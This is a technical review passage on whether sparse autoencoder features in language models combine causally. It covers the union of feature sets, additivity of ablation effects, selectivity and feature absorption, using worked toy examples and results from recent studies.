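# Whether sparse autoencoder features combine causally, and where combined meaning sits in a model's activations

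## What sparse autoencoders do and four meanings of composition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few learned components, called features. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, where many features match something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. In the best-known case, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response (described in Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*).

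Most practical uses involve several features at once. An explanation of a single answer may involve dozens of them, and a request for a short poem about volcanoes in Spanish has at least three requirements that the output must meet together. Features that make sense individually may not make sense in combination. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this directly, largely in preprints from late 2025 and 2026 on small open models. The word "compose" has at least four meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

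### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer reads the hidden state and adds to it, and the last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. A layer's activation space is the set of all possible hidden states at that layer.

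Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which a model represents a concept by a direction in activation space and the strength of the concept by the distance along that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that the hidden state consists of features that a person could understand one at a time, the meaning of each not depending on the values of the others. Linearity means that every feature has its own direction, so that a state in which several are present is a weighted sum:

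$$h = x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + \dots$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of true feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. The vector is a linear function of the strengths, though the strengths can depend on the text in any nonlinear way. The classic evidence for this linearity comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also an engineering argument that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a direction in one step, whereas a concept in a curved arrangement would take several.

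In an informal note in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah acknowledged that the earlier definition had treated two separate ideas as one: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the second, which he called "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". This allows features that need more than one dimension, such as those described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024).

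It is unclear how much of a model the linear representation hypothesis covers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all are. SAEs rely on roughly the strong version, which has been tested less than its popularity suggests. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of papers mainly assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools, including SAEs.

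### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably handles far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model uses more feature directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap somewhat. The overlap can be small because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

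Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network small enough to draw. It compresses a vector $x$ of $n$ feature strengths into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the trained network has two dimensions for five features that are usually present, it gives the two most important features perpendicular axes and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, the network keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

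Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. Sparsity makes this tolerable because two neighbours are rarely present together, and the ReLU with a negative bias can filter out small false readings. Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition and keeps only the $m$ most important features. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Combined inputs are a concern because superposition works best when few features are active at once, and a combined input activates more of them.

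### The autoencoder

If a hidden state really is a sparse sum of directions from a long list, a researcher who sees enough hidden states can try to recover the list. An SAE does this with two linear maps and one nonlinearity. In the common form that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) set out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, the encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate hidden state $\hat h$:

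$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad e = h - \hat h$$

The code has many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions, but nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix with length 1, is its decoder direction. The remainder $e$ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, over a large sample of hidden states,

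$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and the other term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes activations in proportion to their size. A popular variant, TopK, removes the activation penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations for each token.

Take a model whose hidden state has three numbers, and an SAE with six features and zero decoder bias. For the token "shovel" in the phrase "yellow shovel" the hidden state is $h = (5, 4, 0.3)$. Two features are active:

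- "yellow", with decoder direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and activation 2
- "shovel", with decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and activation 5

The decoder adds $2 \times (1,0,0)$ and $5 \times (0.6,0.8,0)$ to get $\hat h = (5, 4, 0)$. The reconstruction error is $(0, 0, 0.3)$. An extra feature along the third axis could remove this error, but with $\lambda = 1$ its activation would add 0.3 to the sparsity penalty and reduce the squared error by only $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the total loss would rise.

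The two directions overlap, so projecting $h$ onto the "yellow" direction gives 5, of which 3 comes from the shovel. The encoder can correct for this because its weights need not equal the decoder's. With weights $(1, -0.75, 0)$, it computes $5 - 3 = 2$, which removes the shovel's contribution.

Nothing in the objective refers to meaning. Makelov and colleagues point out that reconstruction plus sparsity is a proxy for the real aim, since nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, use different terms for the concept the model operates on and the direction the SAE learned. This distinction matters when a test of composition fails, because the failure may come from either the model or the SAE.

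The reconstruction error also contains meaningful information. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as dimensions, and the errors still held 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Larger dictionaries leave gaps too. Olah's 2024 note describes an SAE with 13 million features that had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model, Claude, could answer questions about street intersections there. He took this as a sign that the model has at least a hundred times more features, most of them very rare.

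### Ablation, steering and patching

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions shovels might still have no effect on the model's output. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state $h$ and let the rest of the network run. Here $g(h)$ denotes a number measured at the output, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

Ablation removes a feature and measures the change:

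$$g(h - z_i d_i) - g(h)$$

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which keeps the hidden state closer to the values that later layers normally receive.

Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of a direction, whether or not the feature was active:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha d_i$$

Patching takes a value from another run of the same model. If $z'_i$ is the feature's activation on a second prompt, then

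$$h \rightarrow h + (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

and a researcher can equally replace the whole hidden state $h$ by the other run's $h'$. Marks and colleagues use the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers": if patching one component from the plural run into the singular run raises "are" against "is", that component carries grammatical number, at least on this pair.

All three formulas edit the original $h$, so they preserve the reconstruction error $e$. If an experimenter instead encodes $h$, edits the code and passes on the decoder's output, $e$ is lost. In the example, removing "yellow" should give $(3, 4, 0.3)$, but this method gives $(3, 4, 0)$. In real models, losing the error can obscure the effect under study. When Marks and colleagues deleted the errors of their SAEs on the residual stream, the main hidden state that runs through the layers, they severely disrupted the model. This is the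 reason for adding the error back after the edit.

Ablations that keep the error $e$ can understate how much a concept matters, because part of the concept may remain in $e$. Makelov and colleagues test whether an SAE's reconstructions are *sufficient* for a task by substituting $\hat h$ for $h$, and whether they are *necessary* by replacing $\hat h$ with its average while keeping $e$. If the model still does the task in the necessity test, the information must have been in $e$.

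### Does the whole contain its parts?

One thing that "features compose" can mean concerns the code alone. If $A(\cdot)$ is the set of features active for an input, the claim is that

$$A(\text{yellow shovel}) \approx A(\text{yellow}) \cup A(\text{shovel})$$

I'll call this the union claim. The example comes from Bolik and colleagues, who reason that a shovel does not become less of a shovel by being yellow. On real noun phrases, however, they found that many of the noun's features drop out. The SAE equations don't guarantee the union claim. The network computes the phrase's hidden state in context, so it need not equal the sum of the hidden states for its words, and the encoder's ReLU can switch a feature off after a small shift in $h$. A TopK SAE cannot satisfy the claim in general, because if each part has $K$ active features and these sets differ, their union has more than $K$ features,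 while the code for the whole has room for only $K$.

A model might also have no parts to reuse. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, explains this with coloured shapes, using examples from Thorpe (1989). Suppose a network must represent a red circle, a blue square and so on, with neurons that are either on or off. It could have one neuron for each pair of colour and shape, or it could have one for each colour and one for each shape, and switch on two at a time. It could also give each pair an arbitrary pattern over a handful of neurons, just as four bits can encode sixteen numbers.

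Only the code with separate colour and shape neurons is compositional in Olah's sense. The arbitrary patterns have whole pairs as their basic items, like the code with one neuron per pair, although they look more "distributed". Olah reads these dense patterns as the extreme case of superposition, and he argues that superposition and composition compete for the same space. With $m$ binary neurons, a network can store about $m$ features that combine freely, or exponentially many items that never combine. It can mix the two strategies when only a few features occur together, which is presumably the case in language models.

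In the code with one neuron per pair, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) could detect "red" by summing all the red pairs, even though the network has no feature for red. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model builds combinations out of parts. SAE features can also be ambiguous. If an SAE learns a feature for "yellow shovel" and its "yellow" feature stays inactive on that input, the model may give the combination its own direction, or the combined feature may be an artifact of training the SAE to keep few features active.

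Reusing parts also limits what a linear readout can do. Olah's example is a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With one neuron per pair this is easy. With separate colour and shape neurons, any linear readout $r$ is a colour term plus a shape term, so

$$r(\text{black circle}) + r(\text{white triangle}) = r(\text{black triangle}) + r(\text{white circle})$$

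and the left side cannot be high while both terms on the right are low. The network has to use a nonlinearity, and then the effect of "black" depends on the shape. So a model that satisfies the union claim perfectly may, for some tasks, be *obliged* to violate the next one.

### Do the effects add up, and do they stay apart?

Additivity is a claim about the output: the joint effect of several features equals the sum of their separate effects. For two features, the interaction is what is left over:

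$$I = g(\text{both}) - g(\text{first only}) - g(\text{second only}) + g(\text{neither})$$

Additivity holds when $I$ is zero. The yellow shovel example shows that additivity depends little on the decoder. Below, output A is the first number of the hidden state, and output B is ReLU(first number − 4), which is zero until the first number exceeds 4.

| Features kept | Hidden state | Output A | Output B |
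|---|---|---|---|
| both | (5, 4, 0.3) | 5 | 1 |
| "shovel" only | (3, 4, 0.3) | 3 | 0 |
| "yellow" only | (2, 0, 0.3) | 2 | 0 |
| neither | (0, 0, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |

For output A the interaction is $5 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 0$. For output B it is 1. Ablating either feature alone lowers B from 1 to 0, and so does ablating both, so summing the single ablations would predict a loss of 2 when the true loss is 1. The SAE, its code and its linear decoder are the same in both columns. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) states that, in general, additivity is guaranteed if the rest of the network, from the edited layer to the measured output, is affine (linear plus a constant) over the states under test. Attention, normalisation and the neurons of later layers are not affine, though they may come close over a small enough range, and Ma and colleagues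 found some interaction in every setting they measured. Only experiments can settle how large the interaction is and whether it matters.

Steering usually relies on a different property, selectivity, which means that changing a feature changes only its own concept. Suppose the later layers use output A to measure how yellow the thing is. Effects on A add up exactly, but the "shovel" feature is not selective, because removing it lowers the yellowness from 5 to 2. This happens because the directions overlap and the later layers, unlike the encoder, do not correct for the overlap.

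In the opposite case, the later layers measure yellowness with the encoder's weights, $(1, -0.75, 0)$, and shovelness with $(0, 1.25, 0)$. Each feature then changes only its own measure, but the two features still interact in their effect on output B, which another part of the network might compute from the same hidden state.

Selectivity is an assumption beyond the linear representation hypothesis, although it is sometimes presented as part of it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists it separately as "causal separability", which it traces to Park and colleagues. Under this assumption, concepts that do not logically interfere can be intervened on independently. Park and colleagues pair it with a special inner product (a rule for measuring angles) under which such concepts are at right angles. This can work for a modest number of concepts, but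 no inner product makes more directions mutually perpendicular than the space has dimensions. In a model with heavy superposition, some pairs must therefore overlap under any inner product. Whether the overlap does harm depends on which pairs overlap and what the later layers do with them.

### Does a small set carry the whole?

The remaining claim, which this report calls concentration, is that when a prompt combines a topic, a format and a language, a few features or a subspace of a few dimensions are sufficient to hold all the information about the combination that the model later uses. If this is true, patching that small part from one run into another should transfer the behaviour, and leaving that part out should destroy it.

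A model that gives each combination its own direction can have concentration without the union claim. A single "yellow shovel" feature then carries everything, and the code shares nothing with the codes for "yellow" and "shovel". The union claim can also hold without concentration. Suppose the toy model has a third output, equal to ten times the last number of the hidden state, with a normal value of 3. The code still contains both expected features, and their effects on this output add up trivially, since both are zero. But patching the two features into a run whose hidden state is otherwise blank gives $(5, 4, 0)$ and an output of 0, because everything this output depends on was in the reconstruction error.

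Real experiments seldom give such clear results, partly because "small" has no agreed meaning. Two features are a third of the toy dictionary's six. A hundred features are a tiny share of a real dictionary with millions, but their decoder directions may span a hundred dimensions of a hidden state that has only a thousand or so. The same computation can therefore look much more concentrated when measured by its share of features than by its share of dimensions.

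## Whether the code for a combined phrase contains the codes of its parts

The union claim is easiest to test on a noun phrase, because the noun can stay the same while the words before it change. Bolik and colleagues put a noun into a fixed sentence, "This is a shovel", and recorded which SAE features were active on the noun's tokens. They then did the same for that noun in "This is a yellow shovel". If the code for the phrase contains the code for the noun, the second set of features includes all of the first.

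Their measure of failure is the share of the noun's features that disappear. With $t_0$ for the bare noun, $t_k$ for the noun with $k$ adjectives, and $A$ for the set of features active at the noun, the loss rate is

$$R_k = \frac{|A(t_0) \setminus A(t_k)|}{|A(t_0)|}$$

If "shovel" activates 100 features and 70 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", then $R_1 = 0.3$. $R_1$ covers only half of the union claim, because it doesn't measure whether the features of "yellow" are also active at the noun. The half it covers is arguably more important, because a researcher who relies on a "shovel" feature needs it to be active whenever the text mentions a shovel.

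### A toy model that passes the test

Bolik and colleagues first checked that an SAE can pass such a test at all. They generated artificial hidden states from a known list of true features with nearly perpendicular directions. Each true feature was present with a probability of 20 percent, always at the same strength. After training ordinary ReLU SAEs on millions of these states, they presented true feature $i$ alone, true feature $j$ alone, and the sum

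$$h_{ij} = h_i + h_j$$

They then compared the code of the sum with the union of the two separate codes. With 10 to 100 true features in 50 dimensions, overlap scores were typically between 0.8 and 1. Narrow SAEs did worst, and they more often dropped an expected feature than added an unexpected one.

The result held in 1,000 dimensions with as many as 5,000 true features, provided the SAE was wide enough. SAEs with far fewer entries than true features failed, and scores rose sharply once the two numbers became comparable. Wide SAEs also passed when the true features were decoder directions from an SAE for Gemma, Google's family of open models.

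So neither the ReLU nor the sparsity penalty rules out the union claim. But the toy model has two properties that a language model may lack. Its hidden state for a combination is exactly the sum of the hidden states for the parts, and its true features occur independently, so the training data contain many examples of each feature without the other.

### Real nouns lose 20 to 60 percent

Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 chains, each starting with a noun and adding as many as five compatible adjectives for qualities such as colour, size and condition. They ran the chains through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and through GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

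The loss rate was typically between 20 and 60 percent. It rose by roughly 20 percentage points from the first adjective to the fifth, and it tended to be higher in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's features. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one just before it in the chain, the largest loss usually came with the first adjective. They suggest that the first adjective turns a bare noun into a different kind of phrase, which can then take further adjectives more easily.

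For GPT-2, the failure is partly due to its TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features per token. Suppose they keep 32, and adding "yellow" before the one-token noun "shovel" activates ten new features on the noun. Ten of the noun's original features must then drop out, a loss of 31 percent, however the model represents the phrase. The losses in these SAEs are therefore not evidence against the union claim.

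The Gemma SAEs can pass this test in principle, because the number of active features can vary from token to token. They are JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. Their training still steers the average number of active features towards a target, which may create some of the same pressure.

### What happened to the lost features

A feature that is missing at one layer may have been active at an earlier one. To check this, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred and applied it to the hidden states of all earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, their main example, about 60 percent of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, mostly on the noun itself. The share was lower for features lost in the first and later layers. In the other models, it ranged from around 40 percent throughout Llama to around 80 percent in Mistral.

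This suggests that the model often represents the missing property at some point, but that a single-layer SAE is applied too late to detect it. The evidence is limited because an SAE trained on one layer may activate the wrong features on another layer's hidden states, and because deeper layers have more layers before them in which a feature could appear by chance. Chance appearances cannot explain why the share falls again in later layers.

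Bolik and colleagues also looked at the number the encoder computes for a feature before the nonlinearity. A feature is active when this number exceeds its threshold $\theta$. They counted an inactive feature as near zero if the number lay between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, and as negative if it lay below $-\theta$. In Gemma 3 270M, around 80 percent of the lost features that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun, and few were negative. A strongly negative value would suggest that something in the hidden state pushes the feature down. A value near zero means the hidden state has little along the encoder's weights in either direction. But the near-zero band also includes values just below the threshold, where a small shift would be enough to switch the feature off.

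The other models don't all fit this pattern. In Mistral, nearly all of these features were negative, and in GPT-2 neither group was large. The SAEs for these two models have no learned thresholds, so Bolik and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 0.1. Part of the difference may therefore come from the scale of the SAEs' numbers.

### Features also change when the meaning does not

Adding an adjective changes what a phrase means, but it also puts one more word in front of the noun. Interpreting a loss of 20 or 50 percent therefore requires knowing how many features change when the text changes but the request stays the same. Mei and Ma measured this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using 1,000 short prompts and 27 SAEs from eight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They altered each prompt in six ways while leaving one target phrase intact, then compared the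 features active on the last token of that phrase.

| Change | Example | Original features that go inactive | Active features that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | "The office window was closed before lunch." in front | 47% | 46% |
| Distracting context | a note about bicycles, with the advice to ignore it | 49% | 49% |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request:" in front | 45% | 45% |
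| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" in front | 48% | 50% |
| Punctuation | a comma after "tickets" | 19% | 20% |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 13% | 13% |

Adding an unrelated sentence about a window switches off almost half of the features, about as many as an adjective does in the deeper layers of the models that Bolik and colleagues tested. Replacing Maya with Olivia switches off only 13 percent, even though it changes what the sentence says. The number of features switched off seems to depend more on how much text surrounds the phrase than on how much the meaning changes.

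The two experiments used different prompts and mostly different SAEs, and an adjective modifies its noun in a way that a sentence about a window does not. The comparison still weakens the inference from lost features to lost meaning, because a few stray punctuation marks also produce a loss rate of 20 percent. The adjective chains have no matching control that adds something meaningless, so it is unclear how much of their loss is due to the adjective's meaning.

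Some of the changes recur across variants of the same alteration, so they are not random noise. Mei and Ma call these recurring changes redistribution, and they built a score to find them. For each prompt and type of alteration, they took five variants and kept up to 20 features with large changes that responded in at least four of the five, with at least 80 percent of the responses in the same direction. On held-out variants, the chosen features moved in the expected direction 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for random features from the same candidate pool. So if a wrapper lowers a feature in a few versions of a prompt, it will probably lower it in the next version too.

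Whether this redistribution matters depends on what the features are used for. For both Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, Mei and Ma trained a linear classifier on SAE features to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, froze it, and applied it to altered prompts. Between 4 and 10 percent of the classifier's decisions changed, depending on the alteration. On average, the recurring features contributed more than ten times as much to the change in the classifier's score as other features with equally large weights. Resetting the recurring features, typically about 20 per case, to their original values corrected about 72 percent of the classifier's errors on altered prompts.

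This is useful for anyone who monitors a model through SAE features, since a harmless wrapper can change the monitor's output. However, Mei and Ma reset the features only in the classifier's input, so their experiment doesn't show that the language model itself would have behaved differently.

### Interference, absorption or a changed representation

Interference, for example, could make the noun's features disappear from the code even if the hidden state still contains all the information about the noun. The encoder in the earlier toy example detects "yellow" with the weights $(1, -0.75, 0)$, which gives 2 for the hidden state $(5, 4, 0.3)$. If a third feature adds 3 to the second number, the encoder computes $5 - 5.25 = -0.25$ and "yellow" switches off, although the hidden state still contains its full contribution.

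To test whether interference could explain the losses, Bolik and colleagues added up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions to the bare noun's hidden state, rescaling their sum to the length of that hidden state. In the Gemma models, adding only positive amounts produced losses similar in size to those from real adjectives in some layers, mostly early and middle ones, whereas the losses from real adjectives grow towards the later layers. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, positive, negative and mixed amounts all produced high losses, although the losses from real adjectives are of similar size in all the models. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute but cannot be the main cause, and the mismatch across layers supports this conclusion. But the test is a weak estimate of how much loss interference causes, because a single adjective probably doesn't resemble 2,000 random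 features whose combined length equals that of the whole hidden state.

Another possible cause is feature absorption, which results from the sparsity penalty. Suppose an SAE has a feature for tools and a feature for shovels. Every shovel is a tool, so both should be active on "shovel". If their directions are perpendicular and each has activation 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$. But if the "shovel" direction includes the tool part, one feature with activation $\sqrt 2$ can produce the same vector with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The "tool" feature then stays inactive on shovels but still activates on hammers. In the same way, a feature for some kind of yellow object could keep one of the features for "shovel" from activating.

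*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in features for the first letter of a word, using SAEs for Gemma 2, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption also undermines methods for finding hierarchies among features. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) note in *Tree SAE* that these methods commonly assume a specific feature is active only when the corresponding general feature is.

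A general feature can also replace the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, in which apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared "fruit" direction, and they derive when it pays. Suppose $k$ fruits are present at once, and each differs from the shared direction by a part of size $\alpha$, at right angles to the others. With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per active feature, separate features for the fruits cost $k\lambda$ and leave no error. The shared feature alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The two costs are equal at

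$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

and above this value the shared feature is cheaper. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cheapest code for two fruits uses two separate features, since $\lambda_c$ is 0.5. For three fruits, $\lambda_c$ falls to 0.375 and the cheapest code is "fruit" alone. A single fruit always gets its own feature. The code for the combination can thus omit the codes of all its parts purely because of the penalty. In synthetic data, the formula predicted the point of transition to within 15 percent in all 30 cases that Zhang and colleagues tested.

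Bolik and colleagues argue against absorption as the main cause by pointing to the Gemma SAEs, which are of the Matryoshka type. Matryoshka training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the hidden state on its own, which encourages general features and is known to reduce absorption. If absorption caused most of the losses, these SAEs should behave differently from the rest, but the trends were broadly the same. However, every Gemma SAE in the study was of the Matryoshka type and none of the SAEs for other models were, so the comparison also mixes in differences between models. Some absorption may also remain in Matryoshka SAEs. A more direct test would check, for each lost feature, whether the decoder direction of some newly active feature covers it.

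The third possibility is that the model itself represents a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, and the SAE accurately encodes the difference. Consistent with this, the losses grow with depth, where the model has had more steps in which to combine the words. Many lost features were active at the noun in earlier layers, and most of these are near zero in the Gemma models, as we would expect if the hidden state now represented other content. Mei and Ma provide some causal evidence from Pythia-70M, where added sentences produced especially large feature changes. When they blocked the model's attention to the added text, the changes shrank to between 5 and 10 percent of their original size. Most of those changes therefore come from the model mixing context into the target word's hidden state, so the SAE is encoding a different state.

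The lost features also probably did not all stand for properties of a shovel that a person would list. Bolik and colleagues compared the feature sets of category names and their members, such as "bird" and "penguin". The overlap between the sets had almost no relation to how typical people judge the member to be. The lost features also tended to score slightly lower than the retained ones on an automatic test of interpretability, though the difference was within the error bars. Some of them may track grammar or the noun's position in the sentence, and could drop out without changing the concept.

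A real change in the hidden state probably explains much of the loss, with interference and absorption adding to it in unknown proportions. Even so, a missing "shovel" feature at one layer is poor evidence that the model no longer treats the object as a shovel.

### When a dictionary entry is already a combination

The union test as described so far depends on "yellow" and "shovel" being the right parts, but the dictionary may use others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the coloured-shapes example to dictionaries of different sizes. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine pairs and represent a blue square with just one. The larger SAE's code is sparser, so the training objective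 favours it.

An informal toy experiment from 2024 tested whether SAEs learn individual features or their combinations when the true features are known. It used four true features in two pairs, $x_1$ or $x_2$ and $y_1$ or $y_2$, and every input contained one from each pair. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these two-dimensional hidden states mostly learned the diagonals, each of which represents a combination such as $x_2$ with $y_1$.

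The penalty explains why. Take an input with $x_1$ at strength $a$ and $y_1$ at strength $b$, so that the hidden state is $(a, b)$. Four features along the axes and four features along the diagonals can both reconstruct it perfectly. Their total activations are

$$\text{axes: } a + b \qquad\qquad \text{diagonals: } \sqrt 2 \,\max(a, b)$$

In the first version of the experiment, the two strengths always had the same value $a$, so the sparsity penalty was $1.41a$ for the diagonals and $2a$ for the axes. In the second version, the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the average penalty was still lower for the diagonals, at 0.94 compared with 1 for the axes.

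Readers objected that this was not a failure of the SAE. In the first version, every hidden state lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural axes of the data. The SAE receives only the hidden states, which carry no information about the experimenters' choice to describe them by $x$ and $y$. One of the experimenters agreed that the SAE in that version was not really learning composed features. The objection is weaker for the second version, where the hidden states fill the whole square, but the training data alone still give no reason to prefer the original axes.

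The experimenters also tried inputs with only one true feature present. For these inputs, the axes have a smaller sparsity penalty than the diagonals, $a$ against $1.41a$. By the same arithmetic, the axes have the lower average penalty once such inputs make up more than about 22 percent of the data. When they made up 75 percent, the SAEs found the true features more often but still not reliably, which suggests that training sometimes settled on a poor solution. In the experiments without such inputs, an extra penalty on similar decoder directions did not help, as expected, because the diagonals are perpendicular to each other, just as the axes are.

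In the toy model of Bolik and colleagues, the code for a combination was the union of the codes for its parts. Each true feature often occurred without any particular other one, so a separate entry for each was a good code. In real text, some concepts occur mostly alongside others, which pushes an SAE more toward learning the combination during training. For the same reason, we cannot always tell from the hidden states alone which features are the true ones. The choice of features matters only if something else depends on it, such as how later layers use the hidden state.

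Leask and colleagues looked for combined features in real SAEs. They were testing the hope that a large enough SAE would find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They worked mainly with eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries.

The first test, called stitching, checks whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding features from a larger one. A feature that lowers the reconstruction error supplies something the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates content the smaller SAE already covered, so that content is counted twice. Features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error. The 1,536-feature SAE has 657 of these when compared with the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

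The remaining features resemble ones in the smaller SAE. Some result from feature splitting, where a broad feature splits into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) became three features in a larger SAE: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for encoded plain text. But some features of the larger SAE each resembled several features of the smaller one, as one would expect of a combination such as "blue square".

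To split such features into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It learned to rebuild each direction from about 4 of its own 2,304 entries. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

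The parts also resemble the features of ordinary small SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced each entry of the meta-SAE with the most similar feature from a small SAE and retrained only the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the larger dictionary seems to contain many combinations of features that a smaller one lists separately.

The result of the union test can depend on dictionary size. If "Einstein" has its own entry, the features for "scientist" and "Germany" may not activate on his name, and the union claim fails even though the entry's decoder direction contains both parts. A smaller dictionary could pass the same test on the same hidden state. Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. Size is unlikely to fully explain the results for adjectives, however, since Bolik and colleagues found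 substantial losses in Gemma SAEs with about 16,000 entries as well as in those with 262,000.

The meta-SAE results are good evidence that the features of large SAEs can be split into parts, but weaker evidence about what those parts are. The meta-SAE explains only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition misses nearly half of the variation among the features. Some of the parts also look accidental. For example, the parts of the feature for the Android operating system include one for Californian cities. And because the meta-SAE, like an ordinary SAE, is trained to reconstruct its inputs with few active entries, its entries may be combinations too.

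## Whether the effects of several features add up

Researchers usually measure how SAE features affect a model's output by ablating one feature at a time and ranking the features by how much the output changes. If they then attribute an answer to five features, or steer with several at once, they assume that the separate effects predict the combined effect. Ma and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2026 by removing random combinations of features.

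### Removing features in random combinations

For each prompt, they took the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position and selected the 16 features with the largest activations. Subtracting all 16 contributions leaves a base state $h^0$, which still contains the weaker features and the reconstruction error. For any subset $S$ of the 16, they put the contributions in $S$ back,

$$h_S = h^0 + \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$$

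then ran the remaining layers and recorded a number $g(S)$ at the output. With all 16 features in place, $h_S$ is the original hidden state, so the model behaves as it normally would.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them per prompt by flipping a fair coin for each feature, and used 256 to fit two models of the response. The first-order model gives every feature one fixed effect. The pairwise model adds a correction for every pair of features that are both present:

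$$a_1(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \qquad\qquad a_2(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} \beta_{ij}$$

These have 17 and 137 coefficients, fitted separately for each prompt. The other 128 subsets test the predictions.

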